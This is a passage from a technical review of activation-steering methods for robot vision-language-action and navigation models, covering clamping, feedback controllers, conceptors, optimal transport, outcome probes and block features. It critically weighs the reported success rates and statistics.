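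They trained the probes on rollouts of the unedited model in the same tasks. The model grasped the mug by its handle in only seven of 50 rollouts, so the probe had few examples of the preferred grasp. If the handle was in about the same place each time, the learned direction could encode "reach to this side" and fail when the mug was turned. The direction that selects the banana could likewise encode the banana's position on the table, as could the SAE features that send the arm to an object.

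### Directions that change meaning between tasks

Clamping neurons made the robot use the preferred grasp on the wine bottle less often than it did without steering. In Tcheng and Zhu's experiments, the same "up" neurons lowered the bowl in two tasks and raised it slightly in a third. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another. One label can also cover different behaviours. For example, "slow" could mean that the arm moves carefully or that it is stuck. One of the six "low" vectors on the UR5 had "high" as its second most promoted token.

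Probe directions have this problem too. The rates in $g$ depend on how the later layers use an activation, which can vary with the scene and the instruction. A push that lowers the hand while it carries a bowl may therefore raise the hand while it opens a drawer. In the experiments on named SAE features, Ahmed's group found directions in π0.5 that accurately indicated a movement, but pushing along them produced the opposite movement.

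Researchers can easily detect a reversal before the robot moves by running the model on recorded images from each task, with and without the edit, and checking the sign of the change in the action. This would catch directions that fail to change the action as intended, but not those that cause problems only after many steps.

### Pushes outside the normal range

A model's later layers learn to process the activations that occur in training. If an edit produces very different activations, the later layers' response may be unrelated to the concept behind the edit. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) clamped neurons in OpenVLA at three strengths, trying to raise the robot's hand in one experiment and speed it up in another. The table averages their results over the four LIBERO subsets.

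| Strength | Hand height (cm) | Success, height steering | Hand speed (cm/s) | Success, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 79.2 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| 5 | 79.1 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| 10 | 79.0 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| 20 | 75.6 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |

No strength was useful on average. At strength 5 the edit changed almost nothing, and at 20 the hand was lower and slower than without steering and most attempts failed. The 95th percentile of height, which reflects the highest part of the path, also hardly rose in any subset. This measure is a useful check because the hand spends much of its time near the table, so averages over the whole episode can hide a change during transport.

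The same push can also be larger relative to the activations in one layer than in another. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that activation vectors are longer in later layers, which may partly explain why a fixed push had less effect there. Using a strength tuned at a late layer could therefore push an early layer's activations far outside their usual range.

Choosing the shortest push reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because length doesn't reflect how much each number normally varies. Suppose that in the example with $W = (3, 4)$ the first number usually varies by about 10 and the second by about 0.1. The push (−0.6, −0.8) moves the second number by eight times its usual variation. Lowering only the first number by 1.67 is a longer push, but it changes the prediction just as much and stays well within the normal range.

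### Errors that build up over a rollout

An edited action takes the robot to a slightly different place, where the model receives a different image and the edit applies again. Let $e_t$ be how far the hand has moved from its usual path, $\delta$ the push at each step and $\rho$ the share of the deviation that remains after the model's own correction:

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + \delta.$$

If an edit raises the hand by an extra $\delta = 2$ millimetres at each step and the model corrects a tenth of the deviation each time ($\rho = 0.9$), the hand settles 20 millimetres above its usual path. If the model corrects nothing, the hand is 200 millimetres too high after 100 steps. The same edit can therefore have very different effects on two tasks, even if it changes each action by the same amount.

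A constant push also ignores the stage of the task. When the robot had to put a mug in a microwave, the steered arm in the experiments of Babu and colleagues rose so far that it hit the top of the opening. In other episodes it dropped objects or knocked over things nearby. To prevent this, they adjust the strength $\alpha_t$ during the rollout with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

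$$\alpha_t = K_P\, r_t + K_I\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_t) + K_D\,(r_t - r_{t-1}).$$

Here the error $r_t$ is the difference between a target, such as 30 centimetres per second, and the measured value. The three terms depend on the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. Buurmeijer's controller also adapts at every step, but it responds to a probe's prediction rather than the measured movement of the hand.

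In a second version, Babu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a small network for each task. The network sets the strength of the edit separately for every neuron, and it receives one reward for height or speed and another for completing the task. In principle, it can learn to weaken the edits before the mug enters the microwave.

Both versions kept the success rate on LIBERO close to or slightly above the unsteered rate. With the PID controller, it was 71.0 percent when steering height and 72.5 percent when steering speed. With the trained network, it was 73.9 and 76.1 percent. But the robot kept succeeding because the edits hardly changed its average height or speed. The average height was 79.1 centimetres with the PID controller and 78.7 with the network, compared with 79.2 without steering. The average speed was 14.3 centimetres per second with the PID controller and 14.2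 with the network, compared with 14.2 without steering.

Babu and colleagues emphasise another measure, the area above a threshold, which adds up how far the hand is above a set height over the whole rollout. An arm stuck in the air until time runs out produces a large area. On X-VLA, clamping at 20 raised the area from 162 to 627, although the average height fell by two centimetres and success dropped from 59 to 25 percent. A larger area is therefore weak evidence of successful steering unless we also know how long the rollouts lasted.

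The results for speed on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2 are more encouraging. The trained network raised OpenVLA's average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, while success rose from 40 to 48.9 percent. A constant clamp at 20 raised speed to 25.2 centimetres per second but cut success to 14.9 percent. With feedback, the robot moved faster and could still do its tasks, but each task required training a new controller.

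### Steering robots that navigate

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) applied both clamping and activation steering to models that follow written directions to guide a robot through a building. In DualVLN, they clamped neurons to favour "forward" over "turn". Forward moves increased by 3.2 percent, while left turns fell by 19.3 percent and right turns by 0.8 percent. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8 percent and reduced right turns by 3.0 percent. All the changes went in the intended direction, even though DualVLN's output doesn't use these words for movement. However, each test covered only five episodes.

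They also steered whether another model, AwareVLN, writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. A lower camera with a fisheye lens reduced the share of decisions with reasoning from 12 to 3 percent. They averaged the activations recorded when the model reasoned, subtracted the average from when it acted directly, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at one layer. At strength 1, the model reasoned in 55 percent of decisions, and at strength 4 in all of them. Adding random vectors never raised the share above 3 percent.

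On a physical robot, AwareVLN first ran unedited, and an operator switched on steering when the robot took a wrong route or got stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2 to 74.4 percent, figures that match 43 trials with 16 successes before steering and another 16 among the 27 failures. But the steered model had a second attempt in each of those 27 trials, which began only after a person had recognised the failure, so some of the recoveries might have happened without steering. A fairer comparison would restart the unedited model from the same places, or steer it there with a random vector.

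## Steering toward successful or preferred behaviour with many directions at once

A probe for height gives a direction to steer along because height has a scale. Success has no such scale, since a robot can fail to put a cup on a shelf by missing the handle, gripping too loosely or hitting the shelf's edge, and each mistake needs a different correction. The right correction also depends on the moment. Opening the gripper helps if it has closed too early, but would drop the cup if the robot is carrying it.

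A fixed steering direction can fail completely when the robot makes opposite mistakes. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and its activation is near (0, 0) when the robot grasps the cup, (−1, 0) when the hand passes too far to the left and (1, 0) when it passes too far to the right. If the two mistakes are equally common, the average failed activation is also (0, 0), so the difference between the successful and failed averages is zero. Adding a fixed amount to the first number would help with one mistake and make the other worse. Halving the first number would bring both failed activations closer to the successful one.

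### Filtering activations with conceptors

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steer with this kind of multiplication. They collect 15 rollouts of a task and sort them into successes and failures. At one layer, they average the activations over the action tokens to get one vector per denoising step. They then compute a conceptor for each group, a matrix that keeps the directions along which the group's activations vary a lot and shrinks the others.

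For a direction with variance $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies the activation by the gain $\mu$ that minimises

$$\lambda(1-\mu)^2 + \alpha^{-2}\mu^2.$$

The first term penalises losing variation, and the second penalises keeping it. The aperture $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha^{-2}}.$$

At aperture 1, a direction with variance 9 has a gain of 9/10 = 0.9, and one with variance 0.25 has a gain of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The matrix that applies these gains to all directions at once is $C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$, where $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\alpha$ is the aperture.

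The next step is to find directions that matter in successes but not in failures. Conceptors have counterparts of the logical operations NOT and AND:

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad A \wedge B = (A^{-1} + B^{-1} - I)^{-1}.$$

Miao and colleagues combine the two conceptors as $C_{\text{steer}} = C_{\text{success}} \wedge \neg C_{\text{failure}}$. The table shows the result at aperture 1 for the simple case where both conceptors have the same principal directions.

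| Variance in successes | Variance in failures | Gain for success | Gain for "not failure" | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

In the cup example, failures vary widely along the first number, while successes hardly vary. The combined gain is therefore low, and the filter pulls both kinds of failure towards the middle.

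During a rollout, the edit mixes the filtered activation with the original one:

$$h' = \big[(1-\beta)\,I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\big]\,h.$$

The strength $\beta$ was 0.1 or 0.3 in over 90 percent of the selected settings. At 0.1, the four rows of the table correspond to scaling factors of about 0.97, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.91, so the edit is mild. Only about one percent of the 1,024 dimensions in π0.5's action expert have a substantial combined gain, and the edit shrinks nearly everything else by about a tenth. If the next layer rescales its input to a standard size, as transformer layers usually do, the edit mainly makes the kept directions up to 11 percent stronger relative to the rest.

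The fitting procedure subtracts each group's average activation before computing its variance, so the conceptors contain no information about the difference between the averages. Mean-difference steering uses only that difference, computed from the same rollouts.

### COAST's results in simulation and on a robot arm

Miao and colleagues tested COAST on π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, which has no vision-language backbone. RoboCasa, the most varied of their three benchmarks, changes the kitchen's layout, objects, textures and lighting in every episode. The table gives average success rates in percent. The COAST column uses one conceptor for all denoising steps, and "Fine-tuned" means training a small set of added weights on the same 15 rollouts.

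| Model and benchmark | Unedited | Fine-tuned | Mean difference | SAE | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69 | 53 | 79 | 77 | 94 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71 | 76 | 71 | 79 | 82 |
| π0.5, LIBERO Long | 43 | 40 | 47 | 60 | 76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 31 | 42 | 49 | 55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 50 | 62 | 69 | 75 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | – | 36 | 42 | 45 |

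COAST had the highest average in every row. Using a separate conceptor for each denoising step raised π0.5's success on LIBERO further, to 80 percent. Leaving out the failures and using only $C_{\text{success}}$ reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO to 63 percent but left its success on RoboCasa unchanged at 56 percent.

A control applied the same gains to random directions to test whether any mild filtering would help. On 26 MetaWorld tasks, the control lowered π0.5's success by 3 points, while COAST raised it by 22 and steering with the mean difference raised it by 10, so the choice of directions matters.

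The size of the improvement is less certain. Miao and colleagues say they chose the settings on the 15 fitting rollouts and tested them on 30 new ones. But in an appendix they describe the MetaWorld results as the best success rate over nine combinations of aperture and strength for each task. All 108 success rates listed there for π0.5 with COAST on LIBERO and MetaWorld are multiples of one fifteenth. Thirty rollouts would also allow values such as 0.90, so each rate probably comes from only 15. For a task with a true success rate of 57 percent, the best of nine independent sets of 15 rollouts would average about 76 percent without any edit. If the settings were chosen on the reported rollouts, a good part of the gain on MetaWorld could be luck. The random control is evidence against this explanation only if its settings were chosen from as many combinations.

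The comparison with fine-tuning is also narrow. Fifteen rollouts are few for training, and if they included the failures, the model was trained to imitate those too. On LIBERO and MetaWorld, Miao and colleagues used early checkpoints because fully trained models rarely fail there. In other studies, fully trained versions of π0.5 succeeded on 86 to 96 percent of attempts at LIBERO's Long tasks, more than the early checkpoint did with COAST. Finishing a model's training may therefore help more than steering it. The RoboCasa results for GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy don't have this problem because both models were fully trained.

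On a physical arm, COAST steered the DROID version of π0.5 without training it on the test tasks, which were opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. With 15 trials per task, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points on average. For the microwave, COAST had only one successful rollout to learn from, but the success rate still reached 46 percent. The arm experiments compared COAST with unedited models, but not with the mean difference or an SAE.

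They also applied conceptors from one task to another. Transfer worked better when the two tasks' failures varied along similar directions ($r$ = 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa), but similarity between successes made no difference. The reported gains are unreliable. For a LIBERO task with an unedited success rate of 80 percent, the paper lists a gain of 67 points from another task's conceptor, which would put success at 147 percent. Several other entries also imply success rates above 100 percent.

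### Matching distributions of activations

COAST needs rollouts labelled as successes and failures. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) instead steers how the robot moves, using labels calculated from the model's own actions. To slow the robot down, it collects action-expert activations from 50 episodes and compares the fastest-moving quarter with the slowest.

Adding the difference between the two averages would give the fast activations the slow group's average, but not its spread. Suppose an activation is a single number, with values of 1, 2 and 3 during fast movements and 10, 14 and 18 during slow ones. The averages are 2 and 14, so the mean difference adds 12 and produces 13, 14 and 15. DiMaS instead uses optimal transport, which pairs the values in the two groups to minimize the total squared distance. It maps 1 to 10, 2 to 14 and 3 to 18, which reproduces the slow group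 exactly.

During a rollout, a linear classifier checks whether the current activation belongs to the fast group. If so, the method finds the nearest recorded fast activation, looks up its destination $T$ and moves part of the way there:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, T.$$

In the example, an activation of 2.2 is nearest to 2, whose destination is 14. The default $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the activation halfway to that destination, to 8.1. This value lies between the groups, so the steered activations no longer match the slow distribution. Moving activations all the way to their destinations slowed the robot more but often made it fail.

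Khayatan and colleagues tested DiMaS on π0.5 and SmolVLA with LIBERO's Object, Spatial and Goal subsets. It could speed up or slow down both models, mostly without a large loss of success. It also changed how far π0.5's hand moved vertically, but this reduced success more. In Object tasks, for example, reducing vertical movement left the hand too low to lift things into the basket. Mean-difference and regression steering had inconsistent effects, and attempts to increase or decrease a quantity often moved it in the same direction. On the Long subset, DiMaS slowed π0.5 significantly, while success fell from 96 to 90 percent.

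Khayatan and colleagues also applied edits learned on some tasks to other tasks, both within the same subset and in a different one. The edit for slowing down still slowed π0.5, though the effect was weaker on Goal ($p$ = 0.032). The edit for speeding up transferred less well, with $p$-values of 0.494 and 0.567 on Spatial and Goal. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that successful robots naturally slow down and lower their hands to grasp things, so an edit in that direction reinforces what the model already does.

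The edit acts on the action expert's second-to-last layer. In π0.5, edits at layers 3 to 9 changed the speed in the wrong direction, while those at layers 15 to 17 worked. Because the edit is so close to the output, mixing in activations recorded during slow movements is much like averaging the planned movement with a slower one, as in the weaker injections that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested. Scaling down the commanded movement might have a similar effect, but Khayatan and colleagues didn't compare it with the edit.

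### When a linear edit should change the outcome

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that features such as speed are "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". A linear classifier separated fast from slow movements almost perfectly in SmolVLA's action expert, but shifting the fast activations along the classifier's direction didn't make them look like the slow ones. This result doesn't rule out linear steering, because an edit can slow the arm without matching the whole distribution of slow activations.

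Jeong and colleagues show when a linear edit should work. In their theory, a policy assigns a probability $\pi_0(u)$ to every action sequence $u$, and $\psi(u)$ is the resulting physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. They assume that a linear probe predicts $\psi$ exactly and that the logarithm of the policy's probabilities depends linearly on the representation, apart from a normalising term. Moving the representation by $\alpha$ along the right direction then gives

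$$\pi_\alpha(u) \propto \pi_0(u)\, e^{\alpha\psi(u)}.$$

Sequences that lead to a higher mug become more likely. The average height $J$ can't fall as $\alpha$ rises, because its slope is the variance of the height under the edited policy:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\alpha} = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}(\psi) \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose a policy leaves the mug on the table half the time and lifts it one decimetre the other half. At $\alpha = 1$, the probability of lifting is $e/(1+e)$, or 73 percent, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is 88 percent. If the policy never lifts the mug, the variance is zero and no value of $\alpha$ helps. In this idealised setting, steering only changes how often the policy takes actions it could already take.

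Real VLAs don't meet these assumptions exactly, so Jeong and colleagues tested the idea on OpenVLA-OFT. In this model, a network turns activations into actions, and the probe predicts the outcome of an action sequence. They applied the chain rule through both to calculate how the predicted outcome changes with the activation. They compared the resulting direction with directions that ignore the network. The table gives the median change in millimetres between $\alpha = -8$ and $\alpha = 8$, over 20 states for each quantity.

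| Quantity | Through the action network | Outcome probe alone | Current-state probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the hand | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Height of the yellow-and-white mug | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |

The direction through the action network steadily raised the target quantity in 138 of 140 cases across seven quantities. It also nearly matched the best direction according to the simulator. The probe for the mug's current height predicted that height well, but its direction pointed slightly the wrong way.

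This is consistent with Khayatan and colleagues' conclusion that a direction used to read a quantity may not control it. But it also shows that a straight-line edit can work if it accounts for how the model turns activations into actions. The direction has to be recalculated in every state, unlike the fixed direction used in mean-difference steering. The two groups also tested different kinds of models. OpenVLA-OFT computes its actions in a single pass, whereas in π0.5 and SmolVLA an edit affects ten denoising steps, so the calculation would be harder.

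There is little evidence on steering whole movements. In one episode, Jeong and colleagues recalculated the edit for six consecutive action chunks, which lasted 2.4 seconds. The hand ended 9 centimetres from the white mug when they steered towards it, 20 when they steered away and 11.8 without steering. When they steered towards the other mug, the hand still went to the white one, as the task required, but passed about 3 centimetres closer to the other mug.

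### Features with several directions

These edits need a success label or a physical quantity to begin with. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* looks for multi-directional units without labels. Where an SAE gives each feature one direction, a block-sparse featurizer gives it several, usually three in this study. For block $g$, with coefficients $z_g$ and a matrix of directions $D_g$, the reconstruction is

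$$\hat h = \sum_g z_g D_g.$$

The encoder keeps the blocks with the largest coefficients overall and sets the others to zero. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction can indicate which version of the feature is present. For example, one block in π0.5 responds to containers in both images and text, and words for different containers occupy different places within it. An edit could move the activation from one container to another inside the block. A single SAE feature can only be made stronger or weaker, so changing the container would require editing several features.

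The researchers trained both kinds of featurizer on about 52 million separate token activations from 45,344 episodes. They looked for small sets of features that would redirect the arm from the requested object to another at the opposite end of the table. They then measured, on 52 new comparisons, how much of a full activation patch's effect they could reproduce by editing these features.

| Place of the edit | Blocks needed | Effect with blocks | SAE features needed | Effect with SAE |
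|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token that starts the action, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The method uses fewer blocks than the SAE uses features, but each block contains three directions. At the image tokens, about 20 blocks amount to 61 directions, compared with 36 for the SAE, and the SAE transferred better to new scenes. The advantage of blocks is that they group related numbers into one feature, which makes those numbers easier to find and interpret.

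Blocks steered the policy better than SAE features over whole rollouts. The policy was told to put one object in a basket, while a fixed edit at the noun redirected it to another. Over 60 trials, the policy chose the other object every time with blocks and completed the task in 93.3 percent of trials. With SAE features, it chose the other object in 88.3 percent and completed the task in 75 percent. The difference in completion rates is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

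The researchers placed the objects and the basket at random in each trial. The same edit worked wherever the target was, so it specified a goal rather than a remembered location. However, the policy can already fetch either object when asked for it by name, so the edit gave it no new skill. Edits at image tokens are harder to maintain over a rollout because the relevant part of the image moves.

The researchers also removed an ability from π0.5. They found a feature that is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp, used it to select 1.38 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, and retrained the model without training it on the actions at those moments. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained model took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the ordinary model and 4.3 seconds for one retrained with random data removed. The paper's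 text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds for what seems to be the same comparison, but the effect is large either way. The retrained model still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The feature therefore marked the data from which the model had learned to recover.

### Feedback control in models that predict video

Unfamiliar conditions can also cause failures. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) study world action models, which predict future camera frames as well as actions and are usually built from a video generator. They disturb the model by moving the camera or the gripper's starting position, or by adding noise to the images, and try to make its activations resemble those of undisturbed or successful runs.

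The simplest edit adds the average difference between the two kinds of activation. Hong and colleagues compare it with WA-LQR, which calculates the edit from how far the current activation is from a target. It uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering, which *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies to language models. The network's layers take the place of steps in time. If $z_k$ is the deviation at layer $k$ and $u_k$ is the edit, the method assumes that

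$$z_{k+1} = A_k z_k + B_k u_k$$

and minimises the sum of $z_k^\top Q_k z_k + u_k^\top R_k u_k$ over the layers, plus a cost for the final deviation. $Q_k$ penalises deviations, and $R_k$ penalises large edits. The solution is $u_k = -K_k z_k$, where the matrix $K_k$ takes into account how later layers will transform the edit.

With a single number and a single layer, WA-LQR might correct a deviation $z$ by choosing the edit $u$ that minimises $(z+u)^2 + r u^2$, which gives $u = -z/(1+r)$. For a deviation of 4, the edit is −2 if $r = 1$ and −1 if $r = 3$, and for a deviation of 0 it is 0. WA-LQR does this calculation in a space of 64 directions that capture most of the difference between the two kinds of activation, but its target is still a position along only one of those directions. The edits shrink as the rollout goes on.

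The table gives average success rates in percent on tasks from LIBERO's Long subset.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
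| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

On Cosmos-Policy, WA-LQR improved success by 11 to 32 points. It beat fixed addition by 9 to 10 points under the camera and gripper disturbances, but neither difference is conclusive on its own. Fixed addition did better on noisy images, and the headline improvement of up to 41 percent matches its result there, not WA-LQR's.

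However, the results of fixed addition depend heavily on its strength. With noisy images, Cosmos-Policy succeeded 51 percent of the time at a strength of 0.05, 67 percent at 0.1, 33 percent at 0.15 and never at 0.2. The table reports the best of these results, so an operator who couldn't test several strengths might do much worse. On LingBot-VA, fixed addition lowered success in two of the three tests, while WA-LQR made little difference.

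Hong and colleagues could partly predict how much steering would help. They projected each model's activations onto three directions and measured how well a plane separated disturbed from undisturbed runs, or successes from failures. The separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but poor in LingBot-VA, and steering tended to help more where separation was better. This check takes less work than running a full set of steered rollouts. But separation also varied between tasks, and they had to use it to choose groups of tasks that could share an edit. They know of no way to predict these groups in advance.

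### Recovering an ability or adding one

Miao and colleagues argue that robot models already contain the information they need to succeed, but that the action expert fails to use it. COAST's success is consistent with this, since the method changes no weights and needs at least one successful attempt to fit. But COAST also improved π0-FAST, which has no separate action expert, so the action expert can't be the only problem. An edit might also help by damping activations that disrupt the movement, without drawing on any unused information.

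Running the unedited model many times from the same starting point can show whether steering only recovers an ability. If the unedited model sometimes succeeds, steering may have made an existing behaviour more common. Steering can also produce movements that are rare in ordinary sampling, such as the lifts Buurmeijer and colleagues obtained with their controller. In repeated tests from the same starting points, none of the methods has yet made a robot succeed at a task the unedited model always fails.

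Letting the robot try again is also a practical alternative to steering. If attempts were independent and a failure did no damage, a second try would raise π0.5's success on RoboCasa from 40 to 64 percent, more than the 55 percent it reached with COAST in one try. Real attempts are not independent, because a layout that is difficult on the first try is still difficult on the second, but it would be useful to compare retrying with steering given the same total time.

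The methods also differ in how much data and tuning they need.

| Method | Data for the edit | Tuning | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAST | 15 rollouts per task | Layer, aperture and strength for each task | New layouts of the same task |
| DiMaS | 50 episodes | Same settings throughout, apart from the layer | New tasks and other LIBERO subsets |
| Outcome probe with action network | 12,928 simulated action sequences | One task | New episodes of that task |
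| Block features | 52 million activations | A set of features for each redirection | New positions of the objects |
| WA-LQR | Contrasting runs from one task | A search on one task, reused for others in the same scene | Other tasks in a chosen group |

Only Miao and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning. Their conceptors come from a direct calculation, while DiMaS takes about 85 minutes to compute its pairing for one LIBERO subset. It then adds at most 6.2 milliseconds to each robot step of about 50 milliseconds. Both methods probably take much less computation than retraining a large model, but choosing their settings also takes time because it requires rollouts. Testing nine combinations of settings with 15 rollouts each takes 135 rollouts for one task, nine times as many as COAST needs to fit its conceptors. Miao and colleagues therefore propose choosing the settings from the shapes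 of the success and failure conceptors. This reached 93 percent of the best setting's performance after testing 3 to 8 percent of the combinations.
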